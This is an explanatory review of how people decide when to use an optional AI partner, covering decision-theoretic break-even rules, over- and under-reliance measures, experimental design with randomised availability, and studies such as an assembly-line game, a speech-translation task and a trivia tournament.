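# Optional AI assistance in human-machine teams: how people learn when to use an AI partner that helps in some situations and harms in others

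## What optional AI assistance is and when using it pays

Optional AI assistance is an arrangement in which a person decides, task by task, whether to use an AI partner. For example, a programmer may choose whether to give a bug to a coding agent, or a border officer whether to ask for a computer's opinion on a passport photograph. The AI partner, or agent, improves the result in some situations and worsens it in others, so the outcome depends on when the person uses it as well as on how good it is. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this discretionary or adaptable automation. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) write in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* that operators like to decide for themselves when to switch the support on, but seldom decide well.

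With always-on assistance, by contrast, the agent's output arrives with every task. The person can reject it but cannot avoid seeing it, and seeing an answer can bias their judgement towards it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared the two arrangements. Eighty participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In half of the blocks the model's answer appeared beside every pair, and in the other half it appeared only if the participant pressed a key, which they did on about 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, so the option to decline help did not improve accuracy on its own. When the model was right, participants were slightly less accurate with on-demand advice, because they made more mistakes on the pairs where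 they didn't look at its answer. When the model was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate with on-demand advice, but this covered only 12 of the 160 pairs and the difference could be due to chance.

### Delegation and adoption, advice and action

Using an AI agent can involve two decisions. Delegation is deciding to let the agent act before seeing what it will do, and adoption is deciding whether to accept its output after seeing it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, separated these decisions in a trivia tournament. On some questions, human players made a delegation decision, since they could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering for the team. On others, they made an adoption decision, seeing the AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer. One team muted a teammate that had answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a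 question whose answer was Christ.

A person deciding whether to delegate has only the situation and the agent's past record to go on, while a person deciding whether to adopt an output can also inspect it. Inspection sometimes reveals an error, but it takes time, and a wrong answer can be persuasive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, to mean a sequence of decisions that also transfers authority and responsibility, but the narrow sense is enough for studying a single choice.

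Agents also differ in whether they advise or act. The face-matching model advises, and the participant enters the final answer. The agent in *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) acts. Students managing a website could find and delete a post themselves by clicking through the site's pages, or tell a chat assistant to delete it. The screen jumped to the affected page only after the assistant had deleted the post, so any checking happened after the deletion.

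The form of assistance can matter even when the model stays the same. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with one language model in three roles. As Advisor it proposed a trade that the player could edit or ignore, as Coach it commented on the player's own draft, and as Delegate it traded by itself. On each turn, players chose privately whether to use it. More players preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), yet the groups' combined gains rose significantly only with the Delegate, because players who received advice often altered or discarded good proposals. Most of these changes lowered gains because the model traded better than people do, but with a weaker agent the same habit would have protected players from bad proposals.

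Acting and delegation do not always go together. An agent that shows its plan and waits for approval does act, but the person still decides whether to adopt the plan. Asking for advice is a mixed case because the person spends time or money before seeing the output but can still refuse it.

### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for errors in these decisions come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). It defines *use* as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off, *misuse* as relying on it too much, and *disuse* as neglecting it. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Newer work mostly calls misuse over-reliance and disuse under-reliance, but the 1997 terms are still used. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* includes all four in its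 case against assuming that more automation is always better.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a fault in the automated navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them.

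Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the normal hours. The alarm is correct in about 99% of hours, but over 1,000 hours it sounds about ten times for nothing and once for a real fault. An operator who hears it has about a 9% chance of facing a fault, and may well start ignoring the alarm. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much worse a missed fault is than an unnecessary inspection.

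*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compares relying on an aid with working without it. Relying on the aid is rational when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Failing to rely on it then is disuse, and relying on it at any other time is misuse. It is therefore rational to use a mediocre aid if the person would do worse alone, and to decline an excellent one if the person would do better.

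### The decision rule

The comparison fits in one line. For a situation x, let p(x) be the chance that the agent is right, G the gain if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of asking the agent or checking its output, and v(x) the expected result of working alone. Using the agent pays when

p(x)G − (1 − p(x))L − c > v(x)

Gathering the terms in p(x) gives p(x)(G + L) > v(x) + c + L, and dividing by G + L gives

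p(x) > (v(x) + c + L) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. The agent is worth using when its chance of being right exceeds this value. The break-even reliability rises with c, the cost of consulting the agent, and with the person's skill. It also rises with the loss from a mistake, as long as a correct output is worth more than working alone after subtracting c.

A person working alone often faces the same stakes, gaining G when right and losing L when wrong. If the person is right with probability a, then v = aG − (1 − a)L and the threshold reduces to a + c/(G + L). When consulting the agent costs nothing (c = 0), the threshold is a whatever the stakes, so consulting helps only if the agent is more likely than the person to be right in that situation.

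When a task takes effort, accepting the agent's answer can be the better choice even for a person who is more accurate than the agent. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyse a person who can either accept a recommendation without effort or solve the task themselves, which reduces the payoff by λ. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses β. Here G = 1, L = β, c = 0 and v = a − (1 − a)β − λ, so the break-even reliability is a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, it is 0.75. This person should accept an answer that has less than a one-in-four chance of being wrong, because doing the work uses up half of what a correct answer earns.

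The cost c can be explicit. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants lost 0.1 or 0.18 points for each hint they requested, depending on their group. The hints were always correct, so p = 1 and requesting one was worthwhile whenever G − c exceeded v. But participants had to estimate p themselves, because the experimenters did not tell them how accurate the hints were. Once a person has given up points for an output, that part of c cannot be recovered and should not affect whether they adopt the output.

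People can depart from the rule in several ways. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish recognition errors, in which the operator does not realise there is a choice; appraisal errors, in which the operator misjudges the value of the automated or manual option; and action errors, in which the operator knowingly picks the worse one. Better information about p(x) helps directly with appraisal errors, but it does little for someone who never notices the choice, or who knows the agent would do better and still prefers to work alone.

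### A worked example

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses an assembly-line game in which players accept or decline an agent's verdict on each object. Accepting earns 4 cents if the verdict is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong; declining earns nothing. So G = 4, L = 16 and v = c = 0, and the break-even reliability is 16/20, or 80%. Suppose the agent is right on exactly 80 of 100 objects.

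| Pattern of use | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Never accept | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Avoid 10 errors, but also decline 10 right verdicts | 70 | 10 | $1.20 |
| Accept only right verdicts | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

Always accepting gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents. General caution does not help, because a user who declines 20 objects at random will on average accept 64 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones, gaining 256 cents and losing 256. The user in the third row gains 280 cents and loses 160. That user does better than both the agent alone and a person who never accepts, which researchers call complementarity, but still earns $2.00 less than the maximum.

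The last row is the oracle policy, the best possible pattern of use, which requires full knowledge of when the agent is right. The agent's error boundary separates the situations in which it is right from those in which it is wrong. A user's mental model is their belief about where that boundary lies. If all the users in the table knew that the agent was 80% accurate, they could work out whether always using it is better than never using it, but they still wouldn't know for which objects to decline its help.

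The worth of knowing when follows from the same quantities. Write u(x) for the expected result of using the agent in situation x, the left-hand side of the rule. Then

value of knowing = average of max(u(x), v(x)) − max(average of u(x), average of v(x))

This value is the average payoff from taking the better option in each situation, minus the payoff from the better blanket policy. In the example, it is 3.2 cents per object minus zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines essentially this quantity for a choice between a human's recommendation and an AI's. The value is never negative, since users can always ignore what they know, and it is zero when one option is at least as good in every situation. It is also an upper limit on what people gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information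 in general as the most that a signal could add under optimal use, and people who misread the signal get less.

The most a user can earn depends on what the user can see. Suppose all 20 errors fall among 25 small objects, and the user cannot tell those 20 from the other five. The user then does best by declining assistance on every small object, which earns 75 × 4 cents, or $3.00. Earning the remaining 20 cents would require the oracle's knowledge. For this reason, Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information as those people. By this standard, accepting assistance that turns out to be wrong can still be a good decision. If the agent is right 95% of the time and break-even is 80%, accepting is correct even on the occasions when the agent fails.

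Guo and colleagues also distinguish using an agent too often or too seldom from using it in the wrong cases. The $1.20 user over-relies ten times and under-relies ten times, so the user accepts 80 verdicts in all, as many as the oracle policy does. Advising this user to trust the agent more, or less, would not address the problem. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the whole $2.00 shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good cases from bad. None of it is reliance loss, which comes from a wrong overall rate of use.

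An agent with predictable errors can be worth more to its user than a more accurate agent with unpredictable ones. At these payoffs, an agent that is right on 95 of 100 objects, with no visible pattern to its five errors, earns its user $3.00. The 80% agent earns $3.20 if the user can recognise its errors. Bansal and colleagues (2020) retrained classifiers to benefit the team, using a simulated user who followed the threshold rule. On an artificial dataset, a linear classifier lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the payoff from its actual hits and misses rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The argument that a less accurate agent can be more useful is sound, but retraining lowered that payoff on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths.

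Researchers disagree about how a team should deal with the error boundary. Some expect users to learn the agent's limits by working with it. Others think experience alone is not enough and that users must be taught when to use the agent. Another proposal is to let the system decide, offering help only where it is likely to improve the result. The most restrictive view is that people should not choose case by case at all.

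## How tasks with an optional AI partner are built and measured

To test these views, researchers build tasks in which people can use an agent or work alone, then record their choices and performance. The designer decides how the agent fails, what the user can see and what the user gives up by declining its help, and each decision limits what the results can show. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of design choices in more than 100 papers, calls for common frameworks so researchers can build on one another's results.

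### Choices in designing the task

An experimenter can script the agent's failures, or use a real model and accept its errors. Scripting fixes the error boundary, so the experimenter knows the oracle policy in advance and can move the boundary while keeping everything else the same. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* used a simulated agent to provide hints so that differences in the agent's quality could not obscure the effect of price. A real model makes the kind of errors people meet at work, but sometimes too few to study. The face-recognition model described earlier was wrong on only 12 of 160 pairs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and found that seven simulated the AI.

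Some experimenters have a person play the AI partner. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert controlled the supposed AI teammate, and teams with this teammate still did worse than all-human teams. The drop seems to come from how people behave towards a partner they believe to be an AI, since no real model was involved whose limits could explain it.

Users can learn an error boundary only if it depends on something they can see, such as the size of the objects in the earlier example. Poor choices then mean that the user has missed the pattern or is not acting on it. Without a visible cue, an experiment can test only whether users learn which is better overall, always using the AI or never using it. Even a visible cue helps little when one partner is better everywhere. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel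 reviews were genuine, with a model's help. The model was so consistently better that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little by sometimes following the human instead, so participants had almost no chance to achieve complementarity.

Tasks differ in what a person must do after declining the AI's help. In the assembly-line game, the player just moves on, so only the agent's reliability matters. In the logic puzzles, the participant must keep reasoning while the clock runs, so skill and effort matter too. Experimenters can also vary how many points they deduct for each hint. Participants who lost 0.1 points per hint requested 6.67 hints on average, and those who lost 0.18 requested 3.33, although the evidence for a real difference is weak (one-sided p < 0.10). Varying the deduction helps to separate people who doubt the agent from people who think its help isn't worth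 the points.

Using the agent can also slow people down, even when the experimenters set no penalty for using it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. On the easier tasks, people assigned to use a chatbot took 70.2 seconds on average, while those working alone took 60.2 seconds. Writing the prompt took longer than reading and using the reply.

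What users can learn from experience depends on which outcomes they see. In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants saw the correct solution after every puzzle. Yu and colleagues hid the timer, so participants had only their own sense of which method was faster. Designers can also show only the outcome of the option the user chose. A user who declines the agent's help then never finds out whether it would have been right, so a few early failures may lead someone to stop using a useful agent permanently. Showing both outcomes avoids this problem and lets researchers test whether people can learn when the agent helps and when it harms if they have all the evidence.

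Researchers must also decide how long each choice lasts. If people choose on every round, researchers can see whether they distinguish situations where the AI helps from those where it harms. A setting that lasts a whole session shows only whether people want help in general, because it applies to both. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) included a choice that lasted for one puzzle. Before each puzzle, one group set how long they would have to be idle before help arrived and how many moves it would cover. They therefore had to predict when they would get stuck, whereas another group could press a button whenever they wanted help.

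Finally, users need enough rounds to learn when to rely on the agent. Suppose the agent fails only in a situation that makes up 5% of rounds. A user who plays 20 rounds will meet it once on average, and has a 36% chance of never meeting it (0.95 to the power of 20). If a user who never meets it relies on the agent in every round, the result can't show whether people can learn when the agent fails. Many experiments are similarly short. The main phase of the button-and-timer experiment had five puzzles, and participants who could choose the chatbot in Yu and colleagues' first study did four tasks. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that researchers have mostly measured reliance in one-off interactions and seldom followed how it develops.

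### Existing research platforms

Many ready-made tasks come from research on teamwork, in which the partner is always present. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) lists games such as Overcooked, in which players cook and deliver soup, and the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) classifies such testbeds by task realism, agent sophistication and how much team members depend on one another. This interdependence ranges from members working separately, with the team's result being the sum of their efforts, to everyone exchanging work with everyone else. High interdependence suits research on coordination but hinders research on optional assistance, because a player who needs the partner to finish a dish cannot decline its help.

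*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses a virtual-reality transit game. Players connect train stations that keep appearing across two separate networks, and the game ends if passengers wait too long. Players can carry out each action by hand or ask an agent aloud to do it. Researchers can count requests and delivered passengers, but they cannot readily calculate the oracle policy because the game, by design, has no fixed, known reward function.

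*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) provides real-time games, such as hide-and-seek, in which people watch an agent, rate its actions or take control of it. The agent can learn from this feedback during the session, so its error boundary may move while the user is still learning where it lies. CREW is therefore better suited to studying how people train agents than to measuring how well they learn a fixed error boundary.

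Other platforms provide the software for running an experiment and leave the researcher to design the task. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a system in which a single configuration file defines the pages, the random assignment and the AI agents, so other researchers can inspect and rerun the whole procedure. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian and Tsai, 2025) reports that 88 experimenters used its open-source platform to run studies with 9,195 participants in a year. These systems make it easier to recruit enough people and assign them properly, but the researcher must still decide how the agent fails and what participants lose by declining its help.

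| Platform | Source of the agent's errors | How people use or decline the agent | What declining costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly-line game | The experimenter's script | Accept or decline each verdict | The chance to earn on that object |
| Transit game | A working agent that follows spoken commands | Ask at any moment, or act by hand | Time and attention while both networks run |
| CREW | Agents that can learn during play | Watch, give feedback or take control | The effort of steering |
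| Pairit, Deliberate Lab | Whichever agents the experimenter sets up | The experimenter decides | The experimenter decides |

### Three comparison arms

A complete experiment on optional assistance has three arms, or groups of rounds: one without AI, one in which the AI always acts, and one in which the person chooses whether to use it. Suppose half the rounds are easy and half are hard, and that the person alone succeeds on 90% of easy rounds and 40% of hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 70% of both.

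| Pattern of use | Easy rounds | Hard rounds | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| AI always used | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI used on hard rounds only | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| AI used on easy rounds only | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The last two rows are both possible results in the optional arm. The two groups of users rely on the agent equally often, but one does 15 points better than people without AI and the other does 10 points worse.

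Leaving out an arm can hide a problem. Users who turn to the agent at random on half the rounds succeed 67.5% of the time. Having the choice seems to help them if they are compared only with people without AI, who succeed 65% of the time. The always-used arm shows that they would have done better using the agent on every round. An experiment that compares only constant use with no use can establish that the agent is worth having, but not whether people know when to use it.

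When the AI only gives advice, researchers must also distinguish between always showing its output and always following it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 24.5% when the judge did, but the rate of mistaken decisions did not change. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits on how it would have performed. They concluded that always following it would have produced more mistakes than the judge made.

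### Why availability must be randomised

Without the other arms, comparing the rounds on which people used the agent with those on which they did not can misstate the agent's effect. In the example, the users who choose best call on the agent only for hard rounds. They succeed on 70% of rounds with the agent and 90% without it, so the agent seems to lower success by 20 points. But it raises success on hard rounds from 40% to 70%. The comparison is misleading because it sets hard rounds with the agent against easy rounds without it.

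The error can also make the agent look helpful when people use it badly. Users who call on the agent only for easy rounds succeed on 70% of rounds with it and 40% without it. The agent seems to add 30 points, but their choices have cut overall success from 65% to 55%.

Random assignment of availability solves this problem. If chance decides who has access to the agent, or on which rounds, the mix of easy and hard rounds is the same with and without access. Users who choose well then score 80% with access and 65% without it, a gain of 15 points. When they have access, they use the agent on half the rounds, so the gain on those rounds is 15/0.5, or 30 points, which matches the rise from 40% to 70%. Dividing by the rate of use works only if access affects results solely through use, so the result would be misleading if people tried less hard merely because help was available.

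Yu and colleagues' data probably show this self-selection. In their first study, participants chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). In their second study, participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not, and those who used it reported less effort (1.74 against 2.36). The two studies recruited separate samples, but self-selection would produce this reversal because participants in the first study used the chatbot more often on difficult tasks (57%) than on easy ones (38%).

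The logic-puzzle experiment also allows both comparisons. In the final phase, when nobody had help, participants who had earlier requested hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, against 3.86 for those who had requested none. Hints may have hindered learning, but slower solvers may also have been more likely to request them. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. From the first phase to the last, speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without access, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap hints. That order fits the idea that easy access to help slows learning, but the difference between the cheap-hint and no-access groups could well be due to chance.

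Putting the same people through all three arms requires fewer participants, but one arm can affect behaviour in the next. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had to do two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. Using a separate group for each arm avoids this carry-over. Randomisation covers only the tasks that enter the experiment, and software developers in one trial withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

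### Measuring use

The simplest measure is the rate of use, which researchers should report separately for each situation because the best and worst users in the example could both have an overall rate of 50%. Wu and colleagues divided the number of actions players requested from the agent by the number they carried out themselves, which shows how much players used the agent but not when. In a later study of this kind of training, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange and colleagues (2025) also examined timing and found that teaming with the agent had the greatest impact in the highest-stakes periods. They made this comparison after the fact, so the players who used the agent in those periods may have differed in other ways.

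Regret measures how much a user loses by not choosing as well as possible. Let r(x) be the rate at which the person uses the agent in situation x, with u(x) and v(x) again standing for the expected results of using it and of working alone. Then

regret = average of [max(u(x), v(x)) − r(x)u(x) − (1 − r(x))v(x)]

Suppose a user calls on the agent in 80% of hard rounds, where it helps, and 40% of easy rounds, where it harms. The under-reliance rate is then 20%, and each hard round played without the agent lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The over-reliance rate is 40%, and each easy round played with the agent lowers the chance of success by 20 points. Since each type makes up half the rounds, under-reliance lowers the overall success rate by 3 points and over-reliance lowers it by 4. Regret is the sum, 7 points, so the user succeeds on 73% of rounds instead of 80%.

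That 80% is the best result for someone who can see only whether a round is easy or hard. The full oracle policy also uses knowledge of who will be right on each round. If the human's and the agent's errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 97% of easy rounds and 82% of hard ones, so the oracle policy succeeds on 89.5% and the same user's regret rises to 16.5 points. Most of that regret comes from information the user never had. In tasks with texts or images, where no two cases are alike, researchers may not know how much a user could have predicted. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit by treating every observed result as predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

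### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Measuring regret requires knowing the result of the option that the person did not choose. Researchers usually get this by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This works for studying whether people adopt advice, but it changes delegation, because someone who has already solved the problem saves no effort by handing it over.

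When people play a round without the agent, researchers can often run the agent in the background and record what it would have answered. This doesn't work in tasks like the transit game, where every action changes what happens next. Researchers can instead let people choose whether to use the agent, then overrule a random share of those choices. In the example, users who asked for help on hard rounds would succeed 70% of the time when they got it and 40% when they did not. The 30-point difference is the agent's effect on hard rounds where people wanted help.

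A decision can hide the outcome needed to judge it. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without an algorithm's advice still allows a comparison of how often bail is unnecessary. Suppose an unknown share S of defendants would cause no trouble if released without bail. When the judge works alone, 60% of all defendants are released without bail and cause no trouble. With the algorithm's advice, 63% are. The judge therefore requires bail unnecessarily from S − 60% of defendants in the first group and S − 63% in the second. Random assignment makes S the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the advice reduces unnecessary bail by 3 percentage points whatever S is. Researchers can directly observe the opposite mistake, releasing someone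 without bail who then causes trouble.

### Disagreement over what counts as over-reliance

Researchers do not agree on how to label a decision even when they know every answer. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches. Ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice. Ten took the appropriateness view, which considers only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Two took the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The labels differ most in cases like these:

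| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

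The choice of view can change the result of an experiment. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. On 15 of the 20, the person's first answer is also wrong and they keep it. On the other five, their first answer is right, but they switch to the AI's wrong answer once. Under the traditional view, the person over-relies on the AI in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. Under the appropriateness view, wrong advice misleads them in one of five cases, or 20%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the number of harmful switches by all initial disagreements. If the person also disagrees at first with 15 of the AI's correct answers, there are 20 initial disagreements and the result is 5%.

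The traditional figure is so high because it includes mistakes attributed to the AI that the person would have made anyway. The appropriateness view avoids this by excluding cases where both were wrong, but it therefore provides no information about those cases, and it requires a first answer from the person. It is still the better measure for studying whether access to AI causes harm. Questionnaires cannot replace either measure because trust ratings predict use only weakly.

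Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because this can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should have followed the AI more often. Yet researchers who count errors in such teams often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they label over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, separately from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test, they found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this caused little of their loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

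All three views in the review assume that the user sees the advice before deciding and that each answer is either right or wrong. When assistance is optional, often neither assumption holds. A person who chooses not to delegate never sees any advice, and the quality of a piece of writing or a transit network is a matter of degree. Researchers can still compare results between randomly assigned conditions, which requires scoring the results but not judging whether each use of the agent was right.

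## The view that users learn the agent's limits by working with it

A user who works with an agent and sees the result each time gradually builds a mental model of where it fails. If that model becomes accurate enough, the user can decide when to use the agent without a training course or a second system. Bansal and colleagues support this view with their 2019 experiments on the assembly-line game, but they add that how well people learn an error boundary depends on its shape. They want developers to build agents whose errors follow patterns that people can learn, even if this makes the agents slightly less accurate.

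Another good reason to let users choose when to use the agent is that they may have information it lacks. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take prescribed drugs, even though this isn't in the hospital records the agent uses. With experience, the doctor can learn that the agent's forecasts fail for such patients. An automatic rule based on the same records couldn't identify them.

### The assembly-line game

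In each round of the game, an object arrives on the line, with features such as size, shape and colour. An AI called Marvin recommends whether to label it defective. The player either accepts the recommendation or overrides it with a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer. The game then shows the result and, if the player accepted, adds 4 cents or deducts 16.

Players cannot become experts at spotting defects, because the software randomly sets what counts as defective. They can get a high score only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong. The design separates knowledge of the agent from skill at the task, whereas in most real work people develop both together.

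Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They discarded the results of the worst-performing quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the excluded workers may have tried and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well people learn. The remaining workers' earnings got closer to the oracle's over the rounds.

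One worker's choices show how uneven this learning can be. Marvin, the AI partner, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker was overriding it on small blue circles too, but then mistakenly accepted a verdict on a small red one. The worker seemed to realise only after that mistake that colour was irrelevant. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45, and the worker eventually made the best choice every time.

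The worker's early rule was too narrow, or over-fitted, so the worker over-relied on Marvin for the small circles the rule left out. A rule that is too broad has the opposite effect. A worker who concluded that Marvin failed on all small objects would also have overridden it on small squares, and given up 4 cents each time.

### What makes an error boundary learnable

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties. One of these, parsimony, is how simply the boundary can be stated. "Marvin fails on red squares" is more parsimonious than "Marvin fails on red squares and on small circles". Teams scored higher with a single rule than with two joined by "or". Different workers got different but equivalent rules, so the result doesn't depend on colour being easier to notice than shape, for example. For a given number of features, scores rose when a single rule contained more conditions, because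 the errors became more specific. Longer rules were therefore not always worse, but players did worse when they had separate exceptions to discover.

Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Scores generally fell as it rose. The player has to work out which rule fits. If every feature has two possible values and a rule combines two features, such as "small and circle", there are 12 possible rules for an object with three features and 180 for one with ten.

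Stochasticity is how unreliably the boundary separates errors from successes. If Marvin fails on every small circle and nowhere else, the boundary is not stochastic at all. If it fails on 85% of small circles, the boundary is somewhat stochastic, and if it also fails on 15% of other objects, there is noise on both sides. The payoffs make it possible to work out what accepting earns on average in each condition:

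| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average earnings from accepting: objects that fit | Average earnings from accepting: other objects | Share of players choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
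| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Players coped with noise on one side of the boundary, although more of it made them slower to trust Marvin. With noise on both sides they barely improved. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such boundaries are hard to learn, which is plausible, but players in the last row's condition also had less to gain from learning. Someone who knows only the rule should override on objects that fit it and accept the rest in all four conditions. In the first three, this earns 4 cents more per ordinary object than overriding everything. In the last it earns only 1 cent more, and one wrong verdict cancels the gain from four right ones. Some players may have overridden Marvin because they had little to gain from trusting it.

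Based on these results, developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy should prefer the one with the less stochastic boundary. They should also leave out features that add little accuracy but make errors harder to predict. These aims can conflict, since simplifying a boundary may make it more stochastic.

### Learning from errors that nobody scripted

Marvin's errors followed a rule the experimenters wrote, but Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied learning with a real system, the speech translator Whisper. Forty-five people worked through 16 French passages, each with a question in English that a separate language model answered from the translation. For each sentence, participants could keep Whisper's translation or request a professional one. In a four-sentence passage, a correct answer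 earned 12 points if they requested no professional translations, 9 if they requested one and 6 if they requested two. If they missed the faulty sentence and the answer was wrong, they lost 6 points.

Regret fell with practice overall, and fell fastest among people with intermediate French. Regret rose among the 13 people with only basic French, who could not recognise the signs of an error, because they tended to request more sentences to avoid the penalty.

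Participants quickly learned to react to incomplete or unnatural English and to mistakes caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. Errors linked to topic produced the highest average regret, even though this pattern was the shortest to describe (Whisper did worse on sports and better on science) and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. Han and colleagues suspect that people did not register the topic while working. Users can fail to learn even a parsimonious boundary if they don't notice the feature it depends on.

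Learning how good an agent is overall seems much easier. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to estimate how many questions an AI or another person would get right in sets of 12 trivia questions. Those who then saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. But people expected an AI's performance to vary less across topics than a human's. A user with that expectation can learn the agent's average accuracy within an hour and still not notice the topic on which it is weak.

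### The trivia tournament

Gor and colleagues' tournament provides evidence from skilled people with something at stake. Twenty-three experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 matches with 16 AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. They knew the agents only by nicknames and picked two before each round or match.

In the delegation part of the match, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong interruption lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Muting an agent between questions kept it from interrupting for the rest of the match.

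Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and the teams captured 79% of the gain available to an oracle. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. Teams mostly judged agents on their recent accuracy but also considered the subject, muting them more on music and spatial reasoning, where the agents struggled, and leaving them on for literature and military history. These figures rest on estimates, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly had the agent stayed silent. They also compare muting only with leaving the agents on. Without teams that had no agents, it is hard to tell whether players gained by using the agents selectively or mainly by getting rid of them.

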